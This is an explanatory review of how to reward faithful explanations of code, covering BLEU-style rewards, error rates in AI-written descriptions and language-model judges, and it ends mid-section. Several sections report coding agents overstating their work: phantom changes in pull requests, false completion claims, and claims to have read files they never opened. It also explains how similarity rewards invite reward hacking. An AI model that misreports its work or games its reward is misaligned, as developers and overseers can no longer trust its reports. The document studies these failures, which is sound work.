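# Rewarding faithful explanations of code: how to check that a description says what a program does

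## What makes an explanation of code faithful?

An explanation of code is a description, in ordinary language, of what a program does. Programmers write such descriptions as comments and documentation so that other people can use a program without reading it line by line. They often write them badly, mostly for lack of time, and researchers have tried for decades to automate the job, which they call "source code summarization". The field moved from hand-written templates to neural networks around 2016, according to Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*. Large language models now produce descriptions many sentences long, which engineers use to understand and review code. Wrong descriptions cause developers to misunderstand the code and spend longer debugging, as Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReFEree*.

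An error in a description is especially easy to miss when the description matches what the code appears to do, judging by its names and general shape, but not what it does when it runs.

### One function and four explanations

Take a short Python function, where `xs` is a list of scores and `k` is a non-negative integer:

```python
def top_scores(xs, k):
    ys = sorted(xs, reverse=True)
    return [] if k >= len(ys) else ys[:k]
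```

The first line of the body makes a copy of the list, sorted from highest to lowest. The second returns an empty list if `k` is equal to or larger than the number of scores, and otherwise the first `k` entries of the sorted copy. Here are four explanations of it:

- **E1:** Returns the k highest scores, highest first, or all of them if there are fewer than k.
- **E2:** Sorts highest first and returns the first k if k is less than the number of scores, otherwise an empty list.
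- **E3:** Returns top scores and handles edge cases.
- **E4:** When k is less than the number of scores, returns the k highest, highest first.

| k | Output of `top_scores([5, 9, 2], k)` | Output if E1 were true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [] | [] |
| 1 | [9] | [9] |
| 2 | [9, 5] | [9, 5] |
| 3 | [] | [9, 5, 2] |
| 4 | [] | [9, 5, 2] |

Most programmers who glance at the function will expect E1, because functions with this name and structure usually work that way. But E1 is false for `k` = 3 and `k` = 4, while E2 is true for every `k`. E3 is hard to fault because almost nothing would make it false. E4 is true but leaves out the one case where the function does something surprising.

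A program's behaviour includes its output, its errors and its side effects, which are changes that outlast the run, such as a new file on the disk or a reordering of the caller's list. `top_scores` has no side effects, because `sorted` builds a new list. If the programmer had sorted `xs` in place, the outputs would be the same, but the caller's list would be in a different order. If `xs` mixes numbers with text, the sort stops with an error. None of the four explanations, not even E2, covers side effects or errors.

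Behaviour also differs from intent, which is what the programmer wanted. The `>=` may be a slip, or it may be deliberate, say for a leaderboard that publishes nothing until more than `k` people have entered. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a study of formal contracts that language models infer for programs, counts a program as buggy if it deviates from the intended behaviour on at least one valid input. By that definition, nobody can tell from these three lines whether `top_scores` has a bug. If it does, E1 is a good statement of what the function should do, and a tester could use it to find the bug. But E1 is still false as an explanation of the code, and it hides the bug from anyone who reads it instead of the code.

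### Faithful and plausible

In work on explaining neural networks, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that other researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In this report, an explanation of code is faithful if its claims are true of the program's actual behaviour, regardless of how the model that wrote it reached them. It is plausible if a reader would believe it from the code's names, comments and general shape, whether or not it is true. E1 is plausible but false. E2 is true, though a hurried reader might well suspect that it is the mistaken one.

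Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Nothing in that training ties the text to what the model did, so the explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the real grounds. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. This view is useful for thinking about training because a reward is an incentive.

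Jacovi and Goldberg's advice on evaluation applies only partly to code. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model would not need an explanation of it. With code, however, a careful person can show that E1 is false by running `top_scores([5, 9, 2], 3)`. Someone who reads E1 and only skims the function is still judging plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against human-provided "gold" answers, because these reflect what people think should happen. This warning applies fully to code, because a comment that a programmer wrote with the intended behaviour in mind is such an answer.

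They also want faithfulness to come in degrees, because an explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, because otherwise the explanation could fit nearly anything. For code, we can measure the degree by splitting an explanation into atomic claims (single statements that are each true or false) and counting the true ones, or by counting the inputs on which the explanation holds. The count of inputs depends heavily on which inputs we choose. E1 is right for three of the five values of `k` in the table. It is right for every value if the caller always asks for fewer scores than the list contains, and for none if the caller always asks for the whole of a non-empty list.

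### An explanation as a set of programs

Requiring that a check be able to refute an explanation leads to a more exact definition of faithfulness. Consider the set of all programs that an explanation would be true of. The explanation is faithful if the actual program is in that set, and informative if the set is small.

The closest formal work to this idea is on specifications, which are machine-checkable statements about a program's inputs and outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, treat both a program and a specification as sets of input-output pairs. Write $B(P)$ for the pairs that program $P$ can produce and $B(S)$ for the pairs that specification $S$ permits. The specification is sound if $B(P) \subseteq B(S)$, meaning it permits every pair the program can produce, and complete if $B(S) \subseteq B(P)$, meaning the program can produce every pair it permits. Their example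 is a function that returns the largest element of an array, with a specification that only requires the result to be no smaller than any element. That specification is sound but incomplete, because it permits the answer 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The extreme case is the postcondition `ensures true`, which every program satisfies and which conveys nothing. Huang and colleagues stress that both notions are relative to the program and do not recover any intent missing from the code.

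Put an explanation $E$ in place of the specification, and the set of programs it is true of is every $Q$ with $B(Q) \subseteq B(E)$. The actual program belongs to the set exactly when $E$ is sound. (Side effects and errors fit the same scheme if the "output" in each pair includes them.)

The sets are easy to count in a small case where `xs` = [5, 9, 2], `k` runs from 0 to 4, and every output is a list of scores from `xs` with none used twice. There are 16 such lists, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible programs, counting programs with the same outputs as one. E2 leaves only the real program. E1 also leaves only one, but it is the wrong one, so an explanation can be as precise as possible and still be false. E4 fixes the output for `k` = 0, 1 and 2 and leaves 16 possibilities for each of the other two values, which makes 256 programs, including the real one.

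The number of programs that fit E3 depends on what "top scores" means, and this vagueness lets the writer choose a reading after the fact. If "top scores" means any run of scores from the top of the ranking, including an empty run, then each `k` has four possible outputs and 1,024 programs remain, including the real one. If it means at least one score, the real program is ruled out and E3 is false.

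Rewarding truth alone would therefore reward E4 as much as E2, and E3 too if it is read charitably. Researchers who evaluate specifications encountered this problem early. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a vacuous postcondition gets a perfect correctness score, so *Spec-Harness* measures completeness separately, as does *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026).

### How a reward trains an explainer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each (the reward signal), and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) lists code summarization and comment generation among the tasks researchers have applied this method to.

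*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) sets out a typical training sequence for a closely related task, writing comments on code that a programmer has submitted for review. The model first learns by imitating example comments. The developers then build a reward, which may be a formula or a second model trained to give scores (a reward model). In the final phase, the first model writes comments, and training adjusts its weights to raise their scores. Huang and colleagues note that imitation alone limits a model to the accuracy and coverage of its examples. The final phase can take the model beyond those examples, toward whatever the reward scores highly.

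Huang and colleagues use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward gives them scores $r_1$ to $r_G$, and each response gets an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The code, the truth and the reader's needs affect the update only through $r$. Because the comparison is relative, training reinforces the highest-scoring explanations in a group even if all of them are false. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

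### Text similarity as the reward

When the task is to describe code, researchers mostly use similarity to a description that somebody else wrote as $r$. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025. They list three systems that describe code, one from 2018 and two from 2020, and all three base their reward on textual similarity to a reference. They recommend similarity as the main reward for this task because, in their view, a description succeeds to the extent that it resembles the reference. Yet they also concede that such rewards capture textual overlap more directly than semantic correctness. Three papers are limited evidence, and Masud and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed recent work. But *CL4SE* (2026), a benchmark, also evaluates code summaries with the same family of measures.

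The most common of these measures is BLEU, which came from machine translation. It counts n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. In the form that Haque and colleagues give,

$$\text{BLEU}_n = \frac{\sum_{t} \min\{C_p(t),\, C_r(t)\}}{P(n)}$$

where $t$ runs over the n-grams of the new description, $C_p(t)$ and $C_r(t)$ are the numbers of times $t$ occurs in the new description and in the reference, and $P(n)$ is the total number of n-grams in the new description. The final score combines the values for $n$ from 1 to 4, often with a penalty for very short text. ROUGE, the other usual choice, also counts shared n-grams, and its recall version divides by the number in the reference instead. The program appears in neither formula.

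Suppose, generously, that the reference for `top_scores` is E2, and we compare two candidates with it. The first is E2 with "less than" changed to "at most". It is false because it implies that the function returns all three scores when `k` = 3. The second is a true paraphrase: "Gives an empty list unless k is smaller than the length of xs; then gives the k largest values in descending order."

| Candidate | True of the program? | Single words shared with the reference | Word pairs shared with the reference |
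|---|---|---|---|
| E2 with "at most" | No | 19 of 21 (0.90) | 17 of 20 (0.85) |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 10 of 22 (0.45) | 4 of 21 (0.19) |

If these two were the whole group, the false one would get the positive advantage and training would make it more likely. A boundary condition takes up two or three words out of twenty, and word overlap gives those words no more weight than any others. Haque and colleagues make the same point with single verbs. Replacing "delete" with "add" ruins a summary, while "remove" would do no harm, but overlap treats the two changes alike.

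Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the text, so synonyms get partial credit. This should raise the paraphrase's score, but it probably raises the false sentence's score too, because "less than" and "at most" appear in very similar contexts and the score still doesn't depend on the program.

The example was generous because real references are often worse than E2. Haque and colleagues observe that the quality of the reference summaries in software repositories is largely unknown. If the programmer had documented what they meant `top_scores` to do, the reference would read much like E1. A model that wrote E1 would then earn a near-perfect score for a false statement, and E2 would score lower despite being correct.

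Bae and colleagues found that similarity scores correlate only weakly with factual consistency. They collected summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions and labelled each for factual consistency on a five-point scale, with three human annotators making the final corrections. They then averaged three standard correlation coefficients between those labels and each automatic score. The average correlation was 0.017 for Python and 0.068 for Java with BLEU, and 0.005 and 0.150 with BERTScore. It was about 0.4 for a language model that judged each summary alongside the code. ChatGPT had been used to plant at least one error in every summary, so the figures may not transfer exactly to mistakes that models make unprompted. Still, a mostly correct summary with a local error is the relevant case for a boundary condition.

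Studies of readers also give reason to doubt BLEU, though they bear less directly on whether a summary is true. Haque and colleagues had thirty professional programmers rate summaries of 210 Java methods. BLEU ranked near the bottom of the measures they compared, even at predicting which summaries the programmers found similar. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which BLEU and ROUGE scores did not correlate with how well participants understood the code.

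The survey's recommendation of similarity seems inconsistent with its own general rule. Masud and colleagues advise developers to base a reward on the strongest available source of right answers, and to run the code wherever that takes little compute. They follow this rule for code generation, where tests can decide whether a program works. They class description as a task with only a reference text to compare against, presumably because prose can't be run. But a description can be checked by running the program it describes. One call to `top_scores` can refute E1, provided that someone has first worked out from E1 that the answer for `k` = 3 should be [9, 5, 2].

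## How often do AI-written descriptions misstate the code?

Published error rates for AI-written descriptions of code range from under 2% to about 50%, even for ordinary code and with no errors planted in the descriptions. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count as an error, and from whether they count errors per statement or per description. (Researchers also measure how models describe programs that someone has deliberately altered, but those rates don't show how often an ordinary explanation is wrong.)

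### Comments and summaries of single functions

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) had three language models write comments for 180 Java methods. They checked all 540 comments by hand against the code, the methods it called and the programmer's own comment. They counted a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it misstated the method's behaviour or intent. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, as were about a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

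All three models are long out of date, so these rates are mostly of historical interest. Some of the errors were about intent, and nobody could have detected them from the code alone. Others contradicted the visible code. For example, one method returned "not a number" when a certain parameter was zero or negative, but GPT-3's comment incorrectly described it as throwing an exception.

Another 2024 dataset shows that the error rate depends heavily on what is counted. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeSumEval, a collection of 411 summaries that seven models wrote of unaltered Java code. Eight Java experts checked what each summary claimed about each "entity", meaning a named thing such as a variable, function or data type, often spending half an hour or more on a summary. Of the 9,933 entity labels, 303 (3.1%) were "incorrect", but 130 of the 411 summaries (31.6%)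 contained at least one incorrect entity.

With about 24 labels per summary, an error rate of 3.1% would put an error in about 53% of summaries if errors were independent. The actual figure is much lower, so errors cluster in some summaries. A reward equal to the share of true claims would give a summary with one false claim out of 24 a score of 0.96, even if the false claim is the one about the boundary condition, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero.

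Maharaj and colleagues also classified the errors by cause. They attributed 52.1% to complex code, such as long methods, nested conditions and several functions with the same name. The second most common cause was insufficient knowledge, for example of a library that the code uses. They attributed 13.2% to "name bias", where a model relies on what a name suggests. The clearest example is a method called `getJobID`, which takes a job's name and returns −1. The model described it as connecting to a database and searching for the job's ID. Misleading comments and log messages caused some of the remaining errors. In one case, a model took the format of an input from a line that the programmer had commented out.

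These causes are the annotators' judgements, and the categories overlap. When a method calls a function whose code isn't shown, a model that doesn't know the function can rely on little besides its name. To show that a name caused an error, someone would have to change the name and check whether the error went away.

Maharaj and colleagues proposed "entity tracing" to detect such errors automatically. A parser lists the names in the code, and a language model lists those in the summary. Any name in the summary with no match in the code is suspect. For each name that matches, the method gathers the sentences that mention it and asks a language model whether they describe it correctly. The whole summary is judged inaccurate if the method finds a problem with even one name.

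Averaged over correct and incorrect summaries, the method's F1 score was 0.73 with GPT-4 Omni, against 0.28 when the same model was simply asked to find errors in the whole summary. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real errors that it catches), and its maximum is 1. Tracing is well suited to catching invented databases. It would help less with E1, the false explanation of `top_scores`, because the only variable mentioned in E1, `k`, is in the code, so the verdict would depend on the model's judgement of a single sentence.

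### Pull requests from coding agents

*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* found in 2025 that about 20% of model-written commit messages (short notes attached to saved changes) and 50% of model-written code reviews contained hallucinations. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, often deliver their work as a pull request. This is a proposed change to a shared codebase, with a title and a description, that the project's maintainers merge or reject.

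A study of agents' pull requests gives a far lower number. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analysed 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from public projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They gave each one a similarity score:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. $s_f$ measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed, and $s_t$ measures whether its wording fits the type of task. Gong and colleagues flagged a pull request as highly inconsistent if $s$ was below 0.61. That threshold gave the best F1 on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

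The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, with large differences between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

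The 1.7% is the share of descriptions that the detector flagged, not the share that are false. On the 600 hand-labelled requests, the detector's precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so about a quarter of its alarms were wrong and it missed almost half of the clear mismatches. If those figures held for the whole collection, it would contain about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 clear mismatches, or 2.4%. This estimate is uncertain because Gong and colleagues chose the 600 requests to cover all agents, task types and score ranges, rather than at random, and tuned the threshold on the same labels. They also counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned.

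More importantly, no part of the score depends on what the code does when it runs. If an agent submitted `top_scores` with E1 as its description, the score would very likely be high, because the length would suit a three-line change, the description would mention no missing files, and the wording would fit a new feature. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle mismatches and may penalise short but accurate descriptions.

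Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned descriptions by type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, which is an omission rather than a misstatement, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all pull requests.

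Some of the flagged requests were probably never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In an abandoned request, a phantom change may be one the agent planned but never made. In that case the description is still false, but not because the agent misread the code.

Unfinished work could also explain part of the gap in acceptance. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and maintainers accepted almost none of those. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 51.7 percentage points to about 20. Gong and colleagues found that the association persisted after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the study is observational, and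 a maintainer may reject a request because the code is bad or missing, regardless of the description.

They also report that flagged requests took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. Only 115 flagged requests were merged, and the breakdown by agent covers 112 of them. Those 112 took about 34 hours on average, so a few very slow merges probably account for much of the difference.

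### Why similarity studies look reassuring

Two other studies of agents' pull requests measured similarity between texts and found more favourable results. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with the changed lines of code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They used embeddings, numerical representations of text like those BERTScore compares. With one embedding model, CodeBERT, average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. They conclude that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with the code.

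High scores alone are not enough to support that conclusion. The lowest CodeBERT score for any agent's pull request was 0.72, and half of the scores lay between 0.91 and 0.96. If a description paired with somebody else's code also scored around 0.9, these scores would be almost no evidence of accuracy. The study also covers only merged requests, which excludes most of the cases that Gong and colleagues flagged.

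*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares agents' descriptions of code changes with people's and finds mixed results. For individual commits, agents' messages were closer than people's to a message that another model generated from the code, with median similarities of 0.72 and 0.68, but the generated message may itself be wrong. For whole pull requests, agents' descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less closely than people's did, at 0.86 against 0.88. An agent that repeated the same false claim in both the description and the commit messages would still score well on this measure. Pham and Ghaleb concede that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

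Similarity is a poor detector of false descriptions. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model on their 600 labelled pull requests. It caught most of the mismatches, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms (precision 0.083, F1 0.150). They used a different embedding model from the other two studies, so the exact figures may not carry over. Kang and colleagues tested nine automatic measures, including BLEU and several kinds of embedding similarity, on 141 of GPT-3's code comments. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

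### Agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report for the developer. The report describes the new code and makes claims about the agent's actions and their results, such as that the tests passed or that the bug is gone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents did. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

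Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if it is false or if it goes beyond what the records support, even if it happens to be true. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues stress that 37.24% describes their sample and isn't an estimate for the whole collection. Still, they read the claims one by one, so they could find errors that a score based on length and file types would miss.

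To examine the errors more closely, they collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. One agent reported that a function filtered out sessions from the project's main branch before displaying the rest. The agent had written the filter, and its tests passed. But under one condition the code returned before gathering the list that the filter needed, so nothing was filtered out. This error is much like E1's, since the description is correct for the usual path but wrong in a particular case. In about a fifth of the 339 claims, the agent described behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle.

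Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This figure is a share of complaints, so it excludes every false report that a developer believed.

The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and completion-oriented answers because honest reporting is harder to measure, but they haven't tested this. The rise is not statistically significant within either setting they studied, code editors or command-line tools, so part of it may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common.

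The errors tend to favour the agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted the records.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and recorded which files each agent opened. The researchers had planted defects in the files, so this wasn't ordinary use, but the instructions didn't encourage false reports. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the unread files in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every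 file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read them all.

Model developers now run tests of this kind themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Digital Applied (2026), in a commentary on Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would be a large improvement, though the figure is second-hand and comes from the developer's own test. When Smyth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 review files, it falsely claimed in 39 of 100 runs to have read everything.

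## How often do language-model judges accept a wrong explanation?

Using a language model as a judge is the easiest way to check an explanation against the program itself, because nobody has to run the program, write a test or supply a reference text. The model reads the code and the explanation and decides whether they agree. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for such judges, notes that a judge can score one candidate at a time or pick the better of two. The verdict can be used directly as a reward, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

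To reject E1, the false explanation of `top_scores`, a judge has to account for the `>=`, work out what the function returns for `k` = 3, and compare that with what E1 implies. A judge that only skims the code will accept E1. Two numbers measure how well a judge separates true explanations from false ones: the share of false explanations it rejects (recall) and the share of true ones it accepts (specificity). Either number alone is easy to raise. For example, a judge that rejects everything has perfect recall.

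### Documentation that developers later corrected

In *CASCADE* (2026), Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues measured both numbers on real errors. They present a tool that checks documentation by running tests, and they compare it with model judges. They searched 28 open-source Java projects for commits mentioning "Javadoc", the standard format for Java documentation, and read 4,474 of them by hand. They kept a method if its developers had changed only the documentation, and had done so to correct a false statement rather than a typo or a broken link. After they dropped methods from project versions that no longer ran, 71 remained. They paired each method's code once with the false description and once with the developers' correction.

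The judge was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Kiecker and colleagues asked it either whether the code and documentation were consistent or whether there was an inconsistency between them. They showed the model either the method alone or the whole class containing it.

| Question | Code shown | False descriptions rejected | Corrected descriptions accepted | False among accepted, if half are false | False among accepted, if one in ten is false |
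|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent? | Method | 67% | 42% | 44% | 6% |
| Inconsistency? | Method | 54% | 58% | 44% | 10% |
| Consistent? | Class | 46% | 64% | 46% | 7% |
| Inconsistency? | Class | 29% | 81% | 47% | 10% |

The last two columns follow from the published rates by simple arithmetic. If a share $\pi$ of all descriptions is false, and the judge has recall $r$ and specificity $s$, then the false share of what it accepts is

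$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)s}$$

If the first judge in the table were given 100 false and 100 true descriptions, it would accept 33 of the false ones and 42 of the true ones. So 33 of the 75 accepted descriptions, or 44%, would be wrong, compared with 50% without any judge.

False descriptions are usually rarer than that. Kiecker and colleagues therefore added 743 other documented methods from the same classes, which they presumed correct because the developers had left them unchanged, and drew samples in which one description in ten was false. The first judge's specificity on these samples was .58. Out of 1,000 descriptions, it would accept 33 of the 100 false ones and 522 of the 900 true ones, so about 6% of the accepted descriptions would be false. This is far below the earlier 44%, but only 10% of the descriptions were false to begin with. The two judges that were asked about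 an inconsistency barely lowered the share below 10%.

The four judges were about equally bad at telling true descriptions from false ones, although their results look very different in the table. The first accepted 42% of the corrected descriptions and 33% of the false ones, a gap of 9 percentage points. For the other three, the gap was 12, 10 and 10 points. The wording of the question and the amount of code mostly changed how often the model found fault with a description, true or false. If the verdict were used as the reward, the gap would also be the average difference in reward between a true description and a false one.

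When the first judge rejected a false description, it accepted the corrected version only 26% of the time. It gave the right verdict on both versions in about 12 of the 71 pairs. In six or seven pairs it accepted the false description and rejected the correction, and in the other fifty or so it gave both versions the same verdict. The difference between 12 pairs and six or seven is too small to rule out chance.

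Kiecker and colleagues read the judge's reasons to find out why the choice of question mattered. When they asked about consistency, the model often objected to general style or to missing material such as error handling. When they asked about an inconsistency, it tended to look for a specific word or line that was wrong. Asking about consistency therefore encourages the judge to treat an omission as a misstatement. E2, for example, could fail because it doesn't mention what happens when `xs` mixes numbers with text, even though everything in it is true.

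One of the errors was in the documentation of `startsWithAny`, a method from a widely used Apache library that checks whether a text begins with any of several given strings. According to the documentation, the method ignored case, but it is case-sensitive. The method's own code doesn't show this, because the comparison happens several calls deeper. When asked whether there was an inconsistency, the model mostly answered no, which was wrong, and discussed the general structure and the usage examples. When asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, it sometimes correctly answered no, and in one case it gave the right reason after guessing how the inner method behaved. Calling the method with "HELLO World!" and "hell" shows that it is case-sensitive.

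Combining the four verdicts did little. If one objection was enough for rejection, the ensemble caught 81% of the false descriptions but accepted only 32% of the corrected ones. If all four had to object, it caught 10%. Nor did specialised training help. DocChecker, a model that its developers trained specifically to find mismatches between code and comments, rejected 96% of the false descriptions when it read them line by line, along with 97% of the corrected ones. (Kiecker and colleagues had to retrain DocChecker themselves. Their version matched or beat the published results on its original test data, so a faulty copy is an unlikely explanation.)

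These numbers come from descriptions written by people, whose mistakes may differ from a model's. The mistakes also got past the maintainers of well-kept libraries for a while, so they are probably harder to spot than average. Most importantly, gpt-4.1-mini was a small model when it came out, and much stronger models have followed, so its miss rate is not an estimate for a frontier model of 2026. A better judge should at least catch more of the errors that are visible in the code it sees. To catch an error like the one in `startsWithAny`, it would also need the inner method's code or detailed knowledge of that library.

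### What agreement with human raters measures

Judges look considerably better in studies that compare their ratings of code summaries with people's. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 summaries of 198 long Java and Python functions, some written by the functions' own developers and the rest by five language models. Nine people with degrees in computing rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency, with three people rating each summary. Five models then rated the same summaries.

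GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. Its agreement with the median human rating of content adequacy was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. GPT-3.5-turbo scored below 0.2, and the three smaller models showed no real agreement with the human ratings.

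Crupi and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to start using such judges for summaries. That seems fair for the qualities they measured, but those did not include truth. The judges' instructions defined content adequacy as the extent to which a summary covers all the information that a reader could infer from the code. E1 covers the order of the output, the role of `k` and the edge case, but gets the edge case wrong. A rater who didn't notice the error would score E1 highly for coverage, and a judge that made the same mistake would agree with the rater. Bae and colleagues, whose labels did concern factual consistency, found a correlation of only about 0.4 between a model judge and people.

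GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo were both most lenient with the worst summaries. For Java, people gave GPT-4-turbo's own summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5 for content adequacy and those of CodeLlama 7B, the weakest writer, 2.88. GPT-4-turbo gave the same two groups 4.81 and 3.51, which narrowed the gap from 1.80 points to 1.30. GPT-3.5-turbo gave them 4.98 and 4.46, a gap of about half a point. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, since ratings that already average 4.68 have little room to rise. Still, a reward based on the judges' ratings would separate good summaries from bad ones less sharply than people do.

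Evidence from before that study was limited and contradictory. He and colleagues cite two experiments on code summaries, each with at most a few hundred samples. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE matched human ratings better than model judges did in one experiment, but worse in the other.

### Judging code against a requirement

In most research on model judges for code, the judge decides whether a piece of code does what a requirement says it should, rather than whether an explanation of the code is correct. Researchers prefer to test judges on requirements because test suites supply the right answers.

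Checking code against a requirement and checking an explanation against code both involve judging whether a text matches a program. A requirement is correct by definition, so a mismatch means the code is wrong, whereas a mismatch between an explanation and code means the explanation is wrong. Because the mistakes come from different places, error rates from one task don't carry over to the other. Judges probably go wrong in similar ways, at least in part, because both tasks depend on working out what the code does without running it.

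In a separate experiment, Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge whether functions met requirements from CoderEval, a benchmark with problems taken from real projects. GPT-4-turbo was again the best, but it accepted 50% of the Java functions that failed their tests, compared with 72% of those that passed. For Python, it accepted 35% of the failing functions and only 46% of the passing ones. Changing the prompt made little difference.

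Crupi and colleagues then examined 15 false acceptances from each of the eight models. In 37% of the cases, the judge had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as code that didn't check for an empty value when the requirement explicitly asked for it. In 32%, the judge lacked context because the correct solution depended on other parts of the project. In another 27%, the requirement was ambiguous, so the judge was not clearly at fault. They did not repeat this analysis for summaries, where three criteria and five-point scores made a false acceptance hard to define.

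Crupi and colleagues also tested whether the judges understood the code they had judged correctly. They took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and made two altered copies of each. One was a mutant, with a small change that should break it. The other was rewritten to look different but behave the same, for example with a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 36% of the harmless rewrites in Python and 21% in Java, so some of its success with mutants may come from a tendency to find fault with any altered code.

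### Comments that change the verdict

Changes that have no effect on what a program does can also move a judge's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human submission per problem. They removed all comments and asked six models whether each submission solved the task. Then they repeated the question after making one of six superficial changes. These are the results for GPT-4o on Python:

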